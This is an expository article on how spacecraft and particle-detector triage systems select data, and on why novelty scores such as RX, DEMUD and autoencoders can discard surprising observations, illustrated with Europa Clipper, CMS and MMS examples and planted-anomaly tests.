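# Onboard Data Triage and the Risk of Filtering Out Surprising Observations

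## Why instruments discard most of what they measure

Data triage is the automatic choice of which observations to keep, send first, summarize or delete. Spacecraft need it because their instruments gather more data than their radios can send to Earth, and particle detectors need it because collisions happen faster than computers can store them. AI research assistants, language-model agents that run or analyze studies and report the results to people, do something similar when they condense many results into a few pages. In older systems, scientists wrote the selection rules by hand. Newer systems often use a criterion learned from data, usually a model of what ordinary observations look like. Such a criterion may remove the observations that nobody expected.

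Surprising observations have mattered a great deal. Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026) write in *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, a roadmap for missions to unvisited worlds, that every first visit to a planet, moon or small body has brought surprises, including active volcanoes on Io, plumes on Triton and signs of ongoing geological activity on Pluto. People found these in data that had reached Earth. According to *Space AI* (2025), a survey of artificial intelligence in space, many missions can no longer "collect everything and decide later".

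### Two bottlenecks

NASA's Europa Clipper is on its way to Europa, a moon of Jupiter that scientists think has an ocean of liquid water under its ice. NASA (2026) reported that the spacecraft flew past Earth on December 3, 2026, and *Europa Clipper* (Cangahuala, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) gives April 2030 as its arrival date at Jupiter. All figures for its work at Europa are therefore still planned values.

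Radiation near Europa is harsh, so the spacecraft will collect data during brief flybys. *Enabling Onboard Detection of Events of Scientific Interest* (Wagstaff, Doran and colleagues, 2019) describes a design in which most of the data come from about four hours around each closest approach. The spacecraft then spends about ten days of each 14-day orbit sending data to Earth, and returns about 100 gigabits per flyby. Its instruments can collect far more than it can send, and its storage holds 550 gigabits.

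An imaging spectrometer called MISE shows how limited the downlink is. It measures brightness in 480 wavelength bands for each of 320 by 300 pixels, and scientists can use these measurements to identify salts, organic compounds and kinds of ice. Each data "cube" takes up 527 megabits. Wagstaff and colleagues expected the downlink to have room for only three to eight cubes per flyby, or at most about 4.2 gigabits, because the other instruments need the rest.

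The Compact Muon Solenoid (CMS), a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, has far less time to choose what to keep. Bunches of protons can cross inside it 40 million times a second. Collisions at the collider produce about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data per second, according to the SMARTHEP Network's *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025). A trigger, the fast system that selects which collisions to record, cuts this down in two stages. The Level-1 trigger, built from custom hardware, takes about 4 microseconds for each decision. It passes about 100,000 collisions a second and rejects the other 99.75%. A farm of processors then examines the remaining collisions more carefully and keeps 2,000 to 20,000 a second, depending on how much of each collision it stores, according to *Strategy and performance of the CMS long-lived particle trigger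 program* (2026).

These are round numbers. The average collision rate in the collider's third run was closer to 30 MHz because some slots in the beam are empty, and the Level-1 trigger passed up to 110 kHz, according to *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026). At those rates, the trigger rejected about 99.6% of collisions.

The Level-1 trigger also works from coarse information, because there is no time to read out the whole detector. It uses signals from the calorimeters, which measure energy, and from the muon detectors. Vami (2026) points out in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that a collision rejected at this point can never be recovered. A trigger built entirely around expected signatures therefore limits every later analysis. LHCb, another detector at the same collider, has removed its hardware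 trigger and selects collisions in software from the start, though it runs at roughly a tenth of the collision intensity that CMS handles.

Castaño, Anderson and colleagues (2003) noted in *Techniques for Onboard Prioritization of Science Data for Transmission* that missions without onboard selection also lose data, but earlier, because planners leave instruments switched off when they know they could not send what the instruments would record. Triage should therefore be compared with that loss rather than with an ideal in which scientists receive everything.

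### Deleting, lowering in the queue, summarizing and flagging

People speak loosely of filters "throwing data away", but a filter can do four quite different things to an observation.

| Action | What remains | Can scientists undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting | Nothing | No |
| Lowering in the queue | The whole observation, for a time | Yes, until something else needs the storage |
| Summarizing | A reduced version | Only if the raw data survive elsewhere |
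| Flagging | The whole observation, with a mark that it is doubtful | Yes |

The Level-1 trigger deletes the data it rejects. Europa Clipper instead puts each file into a storage bin with a priority that planners assign beforehand, and a table they can update from Earth sets the order of transmission. The software that Wagstaff and colleagues proposed would adjust these priorities after analyzing the files' content. CMS also has a queue, known as parking, in which it stores raw data until it has the computing power to process them.

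CMS also summarizes, which it calls scouting. *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment* (2024) describes this as trading complete information for higher event rates. The experiment keeps the particles and jets (sprays of particles) that the trigger software reconstructed and does not save the raw data. *Data Scouting* (2017) reports that the resulting records are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Physicists get many more collisions this way, but they cannot redo the reconstruction if they later suspect that it missed something. A flag is the mildest of these actions, since anyone who disagrees can ignore it. Flagging does harm when someone sets a later program to skip all flagged readings.

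Data low in the transmission queue can be deleted without anyone ordering it. The clearest case is the Magnetospheric Multiscale mission (MMS), four NASA satellites that study how magnetic field lines break and reconnect around Earth. They record "burst" data at very high time resolution but can send only about 4% of it. Argall, Small and colleagues (2020) explain in *MMS SITL Ground Loop* how the rest is lost. The onboard memory holds about 48 hours of burst data, while an orbit takes about 84 hours. A scientist on duty looks through low-resolution data, which the satellites send in full, and ranks promising intervals from 0 to 255. The scientist must choose within 12 hours of the observation so that commands to lock the chosen parts of the memory arrive before newer measurements overwrite them. Unselected intervals are overwritten within days.

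The same calculation applies at Europa. If the instruments filled the 550 gigabits of storage, the spacecraft would need five and a half orbits to send the data to Earth, but the next flyby comes after one orbit. Delay is also risky there because radiation can corrupt stored data before the spacecraft sends them.

### Rules for choosing

Castaño and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory worked on rovers that photograph rocks while driving between study sites. They set out three selection rules that mission scientists had called critical.

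In target signature detection, scientists choose in advance the values they want for features such as a rock's brightness, texture and shape, and give each feature a weight. The software then ranks rocks by how closely they match. This is meant to ensure that the evidence a mission was sent to find reaches Earth.

Novelty detection is meant to find things that nobody thought to describe. It gives each rock a novelty score, which measures how far the rock's features depart from the statistical norm for the region, and ranks rocks with higher scores first.

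Representative sampling is meant instead for understanding the region as a whole. The software sorts the rocks into groups and prioritizes the most typical member of each. Castaño and colleagues preferred this to uniform sampling, which would mainly return the most common kind of rock and could miss less common kinds entirely.

These rules can miss some rocks. In one version, novelty detection and representative sampling use the same groups of rocks. Novelty detection favors the rocks farthest from the group centers, and representative sampling favors the nearest. A rock at a middle distance ranks low under both, so its data stays onboard unless someone has written a signature for it. Mandrake's later overview, *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy*, lists much the same tasks and adds creating summaries and estimating scientific utility.

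A random sample consists of observations kept without regard to their content. CMS collects one with a random trigger, and physicists call the result zero-bias data because it has "no bias towards any physics signature" (*Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection*, 2025). Most of a random sample is uninteresting, but it gives a fair picture of what the other rules pass over.

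Castaño and colleagues gave an early example of how novelty detection compares with chance. In August 2002, their test rover took 25 images near Flagstaff, Arizona, showing 178 rocks, one of which was a piece of petrified wood. The geologists who followed the field test remotely did not identify it, but scientists who had studied the images and been to the site counted it among the most important rocks in the set. The novelty ranking placed its image sixth. Selecting the top six images would therefore have kept the petrified wood, but selecting the top five would have dropped it. Six images drawn at random would have included it only 24% of the time. This is a single example, presented as a success, so it cannot show how often the method works. The comparison with the geologists is also looser than the one with chance, because they were running a field test and not ranking these 25 images.

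A learned criterion also needs some prior knowledge of what is ordinary. In the early 1990s NASA planned MESUR, a network of sixteen Mars landers with a data volume of about 100 megabits per lander per day, most of it for the seismometer. *Distributed Instruments for Planetary Surface Science* (Rossi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the planners thought they could cut this to 10 megabits by having software pick out events, but only after scientists understood the seismic environment well enough. Similarly, Wagstaff and colleagues would probably leave their software off during the first of the 46 planned flybys of Europa and use the real observations from it to test and adapt the algorithms.

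### Surprises, rarities and artifacts

A surprising observation is a real observation that conflicts with what scientists expected and that they would want to see. Rarity alone does not make an observation surprising. NASA built MMS to study electron diffusion regions, the small zones where magnetic field lines break. Argall and colleagues put these at about 0.0001% of the mission's first two years. They are extremely rare but not surprising, because scientists had named them as a target before launch. Vami describes a similar problem at CMS, where a single novelty score would mark high-mass collisions as anomalous simply because there are few of them, so the analysts adjust the score's threshold to the mass.

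A surprising observation also doesn't have to be rare. Ono and colleagues report that when the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft first photographed the asteroid Bennu, the ground was so unexpectedly rocky that the team gave up its planned laser-based navigation for touchdown. A score that measured how much each image differed from other images of Bennu would have been low for rocky ground, because rocky ground was common there.

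An artifact is an odd reading produced by the instrument or by data handling, not by the thing observed. Radiation will cause many artifacts in Europa Clipper's data, and Wagstaff and colleagues suggested giving low priority to images dominated by such corruption. That is a sensible use of a limited downlink, but a novelty score measures only how far a reading departs from the ordinary, so an artifact and a real surprise can score the same.

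Finding a known target can also be confused with finding a surprise, because either can be a great discovery. A plume erupting from Europa would be a great discovery, but the mission's scientists have hoped for one for years, and Wagstaff and colleagues have already written a plume detector. Tests of that detector measure how well it finds plumes and give little idea of how it would handle something nobody had imagined.

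### Why missed observations are hard to count

A filter raises a false alarm when it selects an observation that scientists turn out not to want, and it misses an observation when it fails to select one they would have wanted. Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error by allowing more of the other, but fixed downlink capacity limits how many false alarms they can accept.

Argall and colleagues trained a neural network to find crossings of the magnetopause, the outer boundary of Earth's magnetic field, and compared its selections with those of the scientists on duty over five months. The network found 166 of the 219 crossings that the scientists had selected and missed 53. It made 360 selections, of which the scientists had also chosen 257, leaving 103 false alarms if the scientists' choices are the standard. That standard is strict, because most of the intervals the network mistook for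 crossings contained a similar mixture of plasmas.

This count was possible because people had independently reviewed the same low-resolution data, which usually doesn't happen. False alarms use up downlink, but they reach Earth, where people can examine them. Missed observations are usually discarded, so a team that adjusts its filter in response to the errors it can see will mostly be responding to false alarms. Even on MMS, if neither the network nor the scientist selected an interval, its burst data are gone, and the low-resolution record is too coarse to show the electron behavior the mission studies. Argall and colleagues add that for other missions with triggered recording, published accounts mostly omit the selection criteria, and how well the triggers worked is "largely unknown".

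Every selection method has to discard some observations, so a learned criterion should be judged by when it loses ones that scientists would have wanted, compared with fixed rules, human choice or random choice under the same limit. Early evidence suggests that both learned criteria and fixed rules can lose such observations. Wagstaff and colleagues mixed small amounts of ulexite, a mineral that would be of interest on Europa, into real Europa spectra. Their novelty scores ranked it lower than a random ordering would have, because it looks so much like the surrounding ice. At the Large Hadron Collider, according to *DECADE* (2025), existing learned triggers have favored high-momentum anomalies at the expense of lower-momentum ones. Vami reports that a fixed selection designed for jets with two prongs does markedly worse than no selection at all when the signal has three.

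## What a novelty score can and cannot recognize

The traces of ulexite in Europa's spectra scored low because they looked like ice, and a lower threshold would also have let in much of the ice. Other surprising observations score low for less obvious reasons to do with how the scores are calculated.

### Four scores

Local salience compares a pixel with its neighbors. It ran on Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), a NASA satellite that tested many kinds of onboard software. Wagstaff, Altinok and colleagues (2017), in *Cloud Filtering and Novelty Detection using Onboard Machine Learning for the EO-1 Spacecraft*, give the formula:

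S(p) = (1/M) Σᵢ |p − i| P(i)

In this formula, p is the pixel's brightness, P(i) is the number of pixels in the surrounding window with brightness i, and M is a scaling factor, the highest salience possible for that window. Apart from the scaling, the score is the average difference in brightness between the pixel and its surroundings. If a pixel has brightness 200 and everything around it has brightness 100, the average difference is 100. If half the window also has brightness 200, the average difference is 50. EO-1 used a window size of 31 pixels, calculated the score separately in a red, a green and a blue band, and kept the highest of the three. Pixels in the middle of a uniform bright patch much larger than the window have the same brightness as their neighbors, so the patch scores high only near its edges.

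The RX detector (short for Reed-Xiaoli) compares a pixel with the whole scene. In an image from a spectrometer, each pixel is a list x of brightness values, one per wavelength band. The software calculates the scene's mean spectrum μ and its covariance matrix C, which records how much each band varies and how the bands vary together. Wagstaff, Doran and colleagues used this score in their work for Europa Clipper:

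A(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)

With one band, this is the squared distance from the mean divided by the variance. With several bands, a departure from the mean raises the score more in directions where the scene varies little. Suppose two bands each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so a pixel bright in one is usually bright in the other. A pixel one unit above the mean in both bands scores about 1.05. A pixel one unit above the mean in the first band and one unit below in the second scores 20, although neither value is unusual by itself.

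DEMUD, or Discovery through Eigenbasis Modeling of Uninteresting Data, compares an item with what the software has already selected. Wagstaff, Lanza and colleagues (2013), in *Guiding Scientific Discovery with Explanations using DEMUD*, designed it to give scientists a varied selection, since a hundred examples of the same oddity are of little use to someone with time for ten. The score is a rebuilding error:

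R(x) = ‖x − (UUᵀ(x − μ) + μ)‖

U contains k principal components, the directions in which the modeled data vary most, and μ is the mean of those data. The expression in the outer brackets is the closest approximation of x that the model can make from these components, and the score is the size of the difference between x and that approximation.

The software first fits this model to the whole data set and selects the item with the largest error. It moves that item into a set of "uninteresting" data, meaning data a scientist has already seen, and fits a new model to that set alone. It then scores the remaining items against the new model, selects the one with the largest error, adds it to the set, and repeats. Once the software has selected an item, near-copies of it have almost no error and fall to the bottom of the ranking.

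A model with more components can also reconstruct more of the unusual observations. Wagstaff, Lanza and colleagues tested this on an image of Mars in which 18 of 26,500 segments contained magnesite, a mineral that forms in the presence of water. With a fixed model of the whole scene, reaching the magnesite took two selections with two components and 209 with eight. DEMUD took nine selections with eight components.

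Autoencoders also use rebuilding error, but they can model curved patterns as well as straight ones. An encoder network reduces the d values in an observation to a smaller set, and a decoder network expands these back to d values. Training adjusts both networks until the error on ordinary data is as small as possible. The novelty score is that error:

E(x) = (1/d) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where x̂ is the rebuilt copy. Engineers hope that a network trained only on ordinary data will rebuild anything else badly. Nothing in the training ensures this, because the training data contain no anomalies and the network incurs no penalty for rebuilding them well. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that an autoencoder can perfectly rebuild anomalies that lie far away from the ordinary data. A simple linear case shows how. If all ordinary observations have two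 equal values between −1 and 1, a linear autoencoder can learn to store one value and copy it twice. It will then rebuild the observation (1000, 1000) without any error.

All these scores are also limited by their inputs. *VAD4Space* (2026), a benchmark for novelty detection on planetary images, uses 477 pictures that the Curiosity rover took in six wavelength bands, but gives the algorithms only three color channels. If a rock differs from its surroundings only in the information left out, no score can detect the difference.

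### A surprise that fills the scene

RX computes its baseline from the scene it is scoring, so a surprise that covers much of the scene becomes part of that baseline. Suppose a scene has one band, and an unexpected material gives a share q of the pixels the value 1 while the rest have the value 0. The mean is q and the variance is q(1 − q). A pixel of the unexpected material therefore scores (1 − q)²/(q(1 − q)) = (1 − q)/q, and any other pixel scores q/(1 − q).

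| Share of unusual pixels | RX score of an unusual pixel | RX score of an ordinary pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 9 |

When the new material covers 90% of the scene, RX ranks the remaining familiar ground as the most anomalous. If the spacecraft could send 5% of the pixels, RX would select only familiar ones, whereas about 90% of a random sample would show the new material. Bennu's rocky surface was a surprise of this kind.

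RX has a related problem when it is used to choose between scenes. If the software calculates the mean and covariance from the scene itself, the average score over all the scene's pixels always equals the number of bands. For the MISE spectrometer on Europa Clipper, the average would be 480 whether a data cube showed plain ice or something never seen before, so it couldn't help decide which three to eight cubes to send. The highest scores in each cube could still differ.

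One remedy is to calculate the baseline from earlier scenes. If the material covered 1% of those, each unusual pixel in the new scene would score 99, no matter how much of that scene the material covers. However, a change in lighting or in the detector since then would also raise the scores.

DEMUD's changing baseline helps in a different way. We can isolate its effect by leaving out the principal components and measuring only the distance from the model's mean. At q = 90%, the first model has a mean of 0.9, so an ordinary pixel is at distance 0.9 and an unusual one at distance 0.1. DEMUD selects an ordinary pixel first. The new model contains only that pixel and has a mean of 0, which puts every unusual pixel at distance 1 and every remaining ordinary pixel at distance 0. DEMUD therefore selects an unusual pixel second. At q = 1%, it selects an unusual pixel first and an ordinary one second.

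Scientists would thus receive an example of the new material within two selections, whatever its share of the scene. They would not learn how much ground it covers, as they would from a random sample. DEMUD can also overlook a real observation that mixes things already selected, because DEMUD's components may be able to reconstruct it. The variety of its selections also has a drawback, since RX was generally better than DEMUD at finding single planted minerals in the Europa spectra.

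### Rarity depends on the choice of variables

Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect model of the data would not remove these problems. They consider software that can compute the exact probability density of every possible observation and treats those with low density as anomalies. Density is probability per unit of some variable, so an observation's density can change when it is described with a different variable.

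Suppose a measurement x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so values near 0 are rare and values near 1 are common. Another team might record the same measurement as y = x² or y = x⁴. Neither change loses information, since anyone can recover x from y. The new density is the old density divided by the slope of the function, which is 2x for the square and 4x³ for the fourth power.

| Recorded variable | Density | At x = 0.1 | At x = 0.9 |
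|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| y = x² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y = x⁴ | 1/(2x²) | about 50 | about 0.62 |

In the original variable, x = 0.1 looks rarer than x = 0.9. After squaring, the two look equally common, and after taking the fourth power, x = 0.9 looks rarer. The fourth power squeezes small values into a tiny interval, which raises the probability density there.

Selecting a fixed share of the data doesn't solve the problem. The 5% of observations with the lowest density have x below about 0.22 when density is computed for x, but above about 0.97 when it is computed for x⁴. Two teams with identical data and perfect models would send entirely different observations to Earth if one used x and the other used x⁴.

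Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently powerful model, a sound method should give the same result for equivalent descriptions of an observation. They prove that density scores violate this principle in any number of dimensions. Under weak conditions, some reversible change of variables makes the density the same everywhere, so that nothing looks anomalous. Another can give every observation almost any chosen density by altering only one variable.

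A further result shows that converting the data to a standard form, such as a bell curve, and looking for anomalies in its tails is also unreliable. In two or more dimensions, a change of variables can swap the densities of an ordinary observation and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The same results make typicality tests unreliable, which look for observations whose density is far from average rather than simply low.

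The problem can arise without an exotic transformation. In another of their examples, nearly all the pixels in an image are close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark gray. People looking at the image would pick out the white pixels. But the black pixels are spread over a range of colors a thousand times larger than the white pixels are, so both have the same density, and a perfect density score selects only the dark gray pixels.

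The argument assumes that every possible observation has a density above zero. An observation that falls where ordinary data never occur has zero density whatever variables are used, so a perfect model would always detect it. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight noise spreads some probability everywhere. The exception therefore covers only surprises that are impossible under the ordinary model, not those that are merely unlikely.

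Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, found the same effect in simulated collider data. They described each collision by the masses of its two main jets and trained a normalizing flow, a network that estimates density directly. They then trained one on the logarithms of the masses, which physicists often use because jet masses cover a wide range. Only about 20% of the collisions ranked in the rarest 1% using the masses were also in the rarest 1% using the logarithms.

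In simpler tests, they drew ordinary data from one bell curve and anomalies from another centered slightly higher. An autoencoder and a normalizing flow both found the anomalies reasonably well. After one change of variables, both failed to find them, and after another, both ranked the anomalies as more ordinary than the ordinary data.

Shifting or rescaling the data, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change RX scores or how observations rank by density. It can change DEMUD and autoencoder scores, because changing the units of one feature changes how much its errors contribute to the score.

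### What physical knowledge can justify

A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because a change of variables multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. Kasieczka and colleagues learned this ratio by training a classifier to distinguish a reference sample of ordinary data from a second sample that also contained anomalies. The classifier's performance was the same in all the variables they tried. But anomalies made up 10% of the second sample in the simple test, and a single surprising observation doesn't give a classifier enough examples to learn from. If scientists instead specify the second density themselves, they have to guess how anomalies are distributed, as Le Lan and Dinh point out.

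The other reply is that scientists do not choose their variables arbitrarily. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) describes each jet by eight quantities that capture its shape, mass, energy distribution and number of prongs. Physicists have reason to expect new kinds of jets to differ from known ones in these respects. By comparison, Le Lan and Dinh use contrived transformations in their proofs, and they acknowledge that people rarely design inputs that defeat a density score. Their proofs show that detection can fail even with a perfect model, but not how often it fails with sensible variables.

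This is a good defense of using novelty scores, but if physical knowledge has to justify the variables, then low density alone does not make something an anomaly. The score finds departures only in the respects that scientists thought worth measuring, on the scales they thought natural, so it may miss things that nobody imagined. Le Lan and Dinh draw a similar conclusion and recommend that designers state their prior knowledge openly.

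Routine data preparation can also undo a careful choice. CMS rescaled each of its eight quantities to follow a bell curve, a common step that helps networks train. The rescaling goes by rank. If the ordinary values of some quantity formed a low group and a high group, with very few in between, it would place a reading from the gap at the center of the bell curve, where values are most common. That rare reading would look as ordinary as possible on that quantity, though the other seven might still show that it is unusual.

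Kasieczka and colleagues advise trying several sets of variables. This helps, but each set used to select its own observations takes up part of the downlink or the trigger's allowed rate.

### Complexity bias

Another weakness of autoencoders is that they tend to reconstruct simple inputs well and complicated ones badly, whatever their training data contained. Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with an easily copied test in *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*. They trained an autoencoder on one kind of jet and tested whether it could detect another kind, then swapped the two.

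The simpler jets were QCD jets, which come from light quarks or gluons and usually have most of their energy near the center. The more complex jets came from top quarks, whose decay typically produces three prongs. The physicists turned simulated jets into 40-by-40-pixel images and trained each network on 100,000 of them. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary jet, which is 0.5 for guessing.

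The network trained on QCD jets found top jets with an AUC of 0.91. The network trained on top jets found QCD jets with an AUC of only 0.37, so it ranked the anomalies below the ordinary jets more often than above them. Anyone who ran only the first test would have thought the method worked well.

Finke and colleagues traced the failure to what the networks had learned. Even after long training, the networks rebuilt the few brightest pixels accurately but mostly failed to reproduce the dim ones. Images with more non-zero pixels therefore had larger errors, and top jets have more of these pixels on average. Even among images with the same number of non-zero pixels, QCD jets were easier to rebuild. Training on top jets made a network better at rebuilding them, but not enough to overcome the difference.

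Brightening the dim pixels before training reduced the bias. One adjustment, taking the fourth root of each pixel's brightness, raised the AUC for finding QCD jets to 0.69 but lowered the AUC for finding top jets to 0.74. Looking for images with few non-zero pixels found QCD jets at least as well as any of the adjusted networks. The improvement came mostly from reversing the bias, so the same adjustment may not help with other anomalies.

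Complexity bias does no harm if the anomalies are known to be more complex than the background. But new physics could well produce simpler jets, and a smooth patch on a rubble-covered moon might be what a geologist wants to see. Making the autoencoder more powerful doesn't solve the problem in general, because a network that reconstructs everything perfectly gives every observation a score of zero.

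### Repairing the autoencoder

Dillon, Favaro and colleagues (2023), in *A Normalized Autoencoder for LHC Triggers*, changed the training so that it penalizes a network for rebuilding the wrong things. Their normalized autoencoder treats the rebuilding error E(x) as an energy and turns it into a probability:

p(x) = e^(−E(x)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the network can't give high probability to everything. An observation that the network rebuilds well has low energy and high probability.

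Training begins with an ordinary autoencoder. The software then generates artificial examples by a random search that drifts toward inputs the network rebuilds well. Each training step lowers the error on real data and raises it on the artificial examples. If the network can rebuild a kind of jet that is missing from the training data, the search tends to find such jets, and training raises their error. The two effects balance when the artificial examples have the same distribution as the real ones.

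On the swapped test, this raised the AUC for finding QCD jets among top jets from 0.58 to 0.89. (The starting AUC was higher than in Finke and colleagues' test, which used a different network and image processing.) In the easier direction, the AUC rose from 0.875 to 0.91. However, some QCD jets still scored the same as typical top jets.

A normalized autoencoder's scores still depend on the choice of variables, because it is trained to estimate the density of the data, and Le Lan and Dinh's argument applies even to a perfect density. Dillon and colleagues observed this dependence when they searched for two hypothetical kinds of jet linked to dark matter. Raising the pixel values to a power near 0.5 before training favored one kind, and a power near 0.01 favored the other. They suggested 0.2 as a compromise, which they could find only because they had examples of both signals.

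The CMS Collaboration tested the repair on a harder problem. It simulated semivisible jets, in which some of the particles are dark matter and escape detection, against a background of top-quark events. A plain autoencoder had an AUC close to 0.5. The score improved early in training, then got worse as the network became better at rebuilding the background, because the network was also learning to rebuild the signal. Narrowing the network's middle layer from six values to as few as two made no difference.

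The normalized autoencoder did better for a time but was unstable. In its original form, the errors eventually grew without limit. A modified version trained smoothly and separated the two kinds of jet, but after about 4,000 passes through the data it also began to reconstruct the signal. The quantities tracked during training did not reveal this. The physicists could detect it only because they had simulated signals to test with, which would not be available to someone looking for an unknown signal.

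CMS then found a warning sign that doesn't require a known signal. The Wasserstein distance between the training data and the network's artificial examples rose sharply when the collapse began. This distance measures how much work it would take to turn one distribution into another by moving its points. CMS then trained networks to minimize it directly. These networks were stable, performed best where the distance was smallest, and separated the signals from the background at least as well as any earlier version. Training can take up to ten times longer, but scoring a jet takes no longer than with an ordinary autoencoder, which matters for a trigger.

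The repair therefore appears to work once the training method changes, at least for this family of signals and one simulated background. The result still depends on the eight chosen quantities, because CMS uses them to measure the Wasserstein distance. It also does not cover the anomaly triggers already running at CMS, which use other kinds of autoencoder and have their own biases.

### Artifacts and the downlink budget

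Artifacts could crowd out a surprise even if the score had none of these faults. Suppose a spacecraft collects 10,000 observations and has room to send 50. One is a real surprise, and 100 are artifacts that score at least as high. If all the artifacts score higher, they fill the entire downlink and the surprise, ranked 101st, is not sent. If they all tie with the surprise and the software breaks ties at random, the surprise has a 50 in 101 chance of being sent.

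The score ranks the surprise very well, above 9,899 of the other 9,999 observations, or 99% of them. But if the artifacts all score higher, the surprise has no chance of being sent to Earth, whereas a random selection of 50 observations would have included it 0.5% of the time. A measure that averages over the whole ranking, such as the AUC, can therefore be a poor guide when only the top 0.5% of observations are sent.

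DEMUD would help if the artifacts resembled one another. If all 100 were the same stripe from a faulty detector row, selecting one would push the others down the ranking. Radiation hits are harder to handle because they strike different pixels each time, so having one in the model does little to help it reconstruct the next. Wagstaff, Lanza and colleagues also allow known artifacts to be put in the "uninteresting" set from the start. DEMUD then avoids using its first few selections on them, but it also gives a lower score to any real observation that looks like one.

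Engineers can instead remove artifacts before scoring. In the example, a filter would have to remove at least 51 of the 100 artifacts, without removing the surprise, to guarantee that the surprise was sent. A filter that removed 90 artifacts but also one in five real oddities would give the surprise an 80% chance of being sent. That is a large improvement, but a loss would be hard to notice because the filter would have discarded the surprise as an artifact before scoring. For their Mars test, Wagstaff, Lanza and colleagues averaged neighboring pixels into segments and applied a median filter to remove isolated noise. Both steps made the data cleaner, but either could have hidden a real feature only one pixel wide.

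## Tests with anomalies planted in advance

To estimate how often a filter loses surprising observations, developers usually run a planted-signal test. They insert known anomalies into real or simulated data, run the filter, and count how many it keeps when it can select only a fixed amount of data. If they plant 100 anomalies and 70 rank high enough to fit into the downlink, the filter has missed 30.

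Developers know where they planted each anomaly, so they can count exactly how many the filter misses, but the count applies only to the kinds they planted. Planting thousands of copies of one kind makes the result for that kind more precise but gives no information about other kinds. Even if a filter finds all 12 kinds in a random sample of those the mission might encounter, it could still miss up to 22% of all such kinds, at the usual 95% confidence level. In practice, developers plant the kinds they can think of and have data for, not a random sample, so even this limit may not hold.

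### Hot spots, minerals and plumes at Europa

Wagstaff and colleagues tested software for three of Europa Clipper's instruments in 2019, more than four years before the planned launch. The instruments had not yet produced any data, so the researchers used simulations and images from older spacecraft.

Their first test concerned hot spots, which could mark places where material has recently reached the surface from below. They simulated 5,000 observations by the spacecraft's thermal camera, E-THEMIS. In each one, the spacecraft was at a random point within 50,000 kilometers of closest approach on one of the 46 planned flybys. They then added a circular hot spot with a radius between 1 meter and 25 kilometers and a temperature between 130 and 275 K. The detector marked every pixel that appeared warmer than 140 K (about −133 °C).

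It found spots at 170 K, about as warm as the "tiger stripes" on Saturn's moon Enceladus, even when they filled only about a fifth of a pixel. From 50,000 kilometers away, such a spot covers 40 square kilometers. An instrument on the earlier Galileo spacecraft could have missed spots of up to 100 square kilometers.

A fifth of a pixel is enough because thermal radiation rises steeply with temperature. At wavelengths near 11 micrometers, ground at 170 K emits about five times as much radiation as ground at 140 K, so a 170 K spot covering a fifth of a pixel makes the whole pixel appear to be at 140 K. By the same calculation, a 150 K spot would have to fill about half the pixel, and a 135 K spot would stay below the threshold whatever its size.

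The threshold was high enough that every detection in the simulation was real, but the simulated noise was mild and left out radiation hits, which can brighten a pixel much as a hot spot does. The test therefore measured misses well but showed little about how many false alarms would compete for the downlink.

The mineral test used a real background, an observation of Europa by Galileo's infrared spectrometer. The researchers chose a pixel at random and mixed its spectrum x with the laboratory spectrum s of a mineral:

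x′ = f s + (1 − f) x

Here f is the mineral's share of the pixel. They ranked all the pixels by novelty and recorded the altered pixel's rank, repeating this 100 times for each of 12 minerals. They compared the RX and DEMUD scores with a matched filter, which is given the mineral's spectrum and searches only for that. The matched filter gives an upper bound on how easily a novelty score could find the mineral.

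| Mineral | Contains water | RX | DEMUD | Matched filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfur | No | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Olivine | No | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.02 |
| Chromite | No | 66 | 92 | 5.7 |
| Bloedite | Yes | 24 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Epsomite | Yes | 59 | 65 | 3.9 |
| Opal | Yes | 257 | 197 | 32 |
| Ulexite | Yes | 283 | 391 | 34 |

The numbers are average ranks over all mixtures, with 0 as first place. A random order would give about 317. Ulexite and other minerals that contain water generally blended into the ice and were the hardest to find. These include hydrated salts, which are among the minerals that scientists most want to find there, according to Wagstaff, Blaney and colleagues, in *Spectral Anomaly Detection for the Mapping Imaging Spectrometer for Europa (MISE)*. A small amount of ulexite can even make a pixel look more ordinary, because adding ulexite first moves the mixture toward the scene's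 average and then away from it.

The matched filter did far better than the novelty scores on every difficult mineral. Scientists should therefore search directly for any target they can name in advance and reserve novelty scores for everything else.

This test was more realistic than the thermal one because the data also contained real faults that could be selected instead of the planted pixel. In the same kind of Galileo data, DEMUD also picked out a vertical stripe that was an artifact. But each trial altered only one pixel in a scene of a little over 600. The test did not cover a surprise that fills half the scene, or the decision Europa Clipper would face in choosing three to eight data cubes of 96,000 pixels each. Wagstaff, Blaney and colleagues suggest avoiding that choice by cropping the area around an anomaly and sending only that.

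To test plume detection, the researchers collected 308 real images of Europa and other small worlds and marked the plumes by hand instead of planting them. Their software finds the edge of the moon and looks for bright patches in a ring just outside it. It reached an AUC of 0.77 when it adapted its brightness threshold to each image. With a fixed threshold, the AUC was 0.52, little better than guessing. One image showed a plume from Enceladus with the moon out of view, and the software fitted a circle to stray pixels. The researchers would use it only on images that show enough of the moon's edge.

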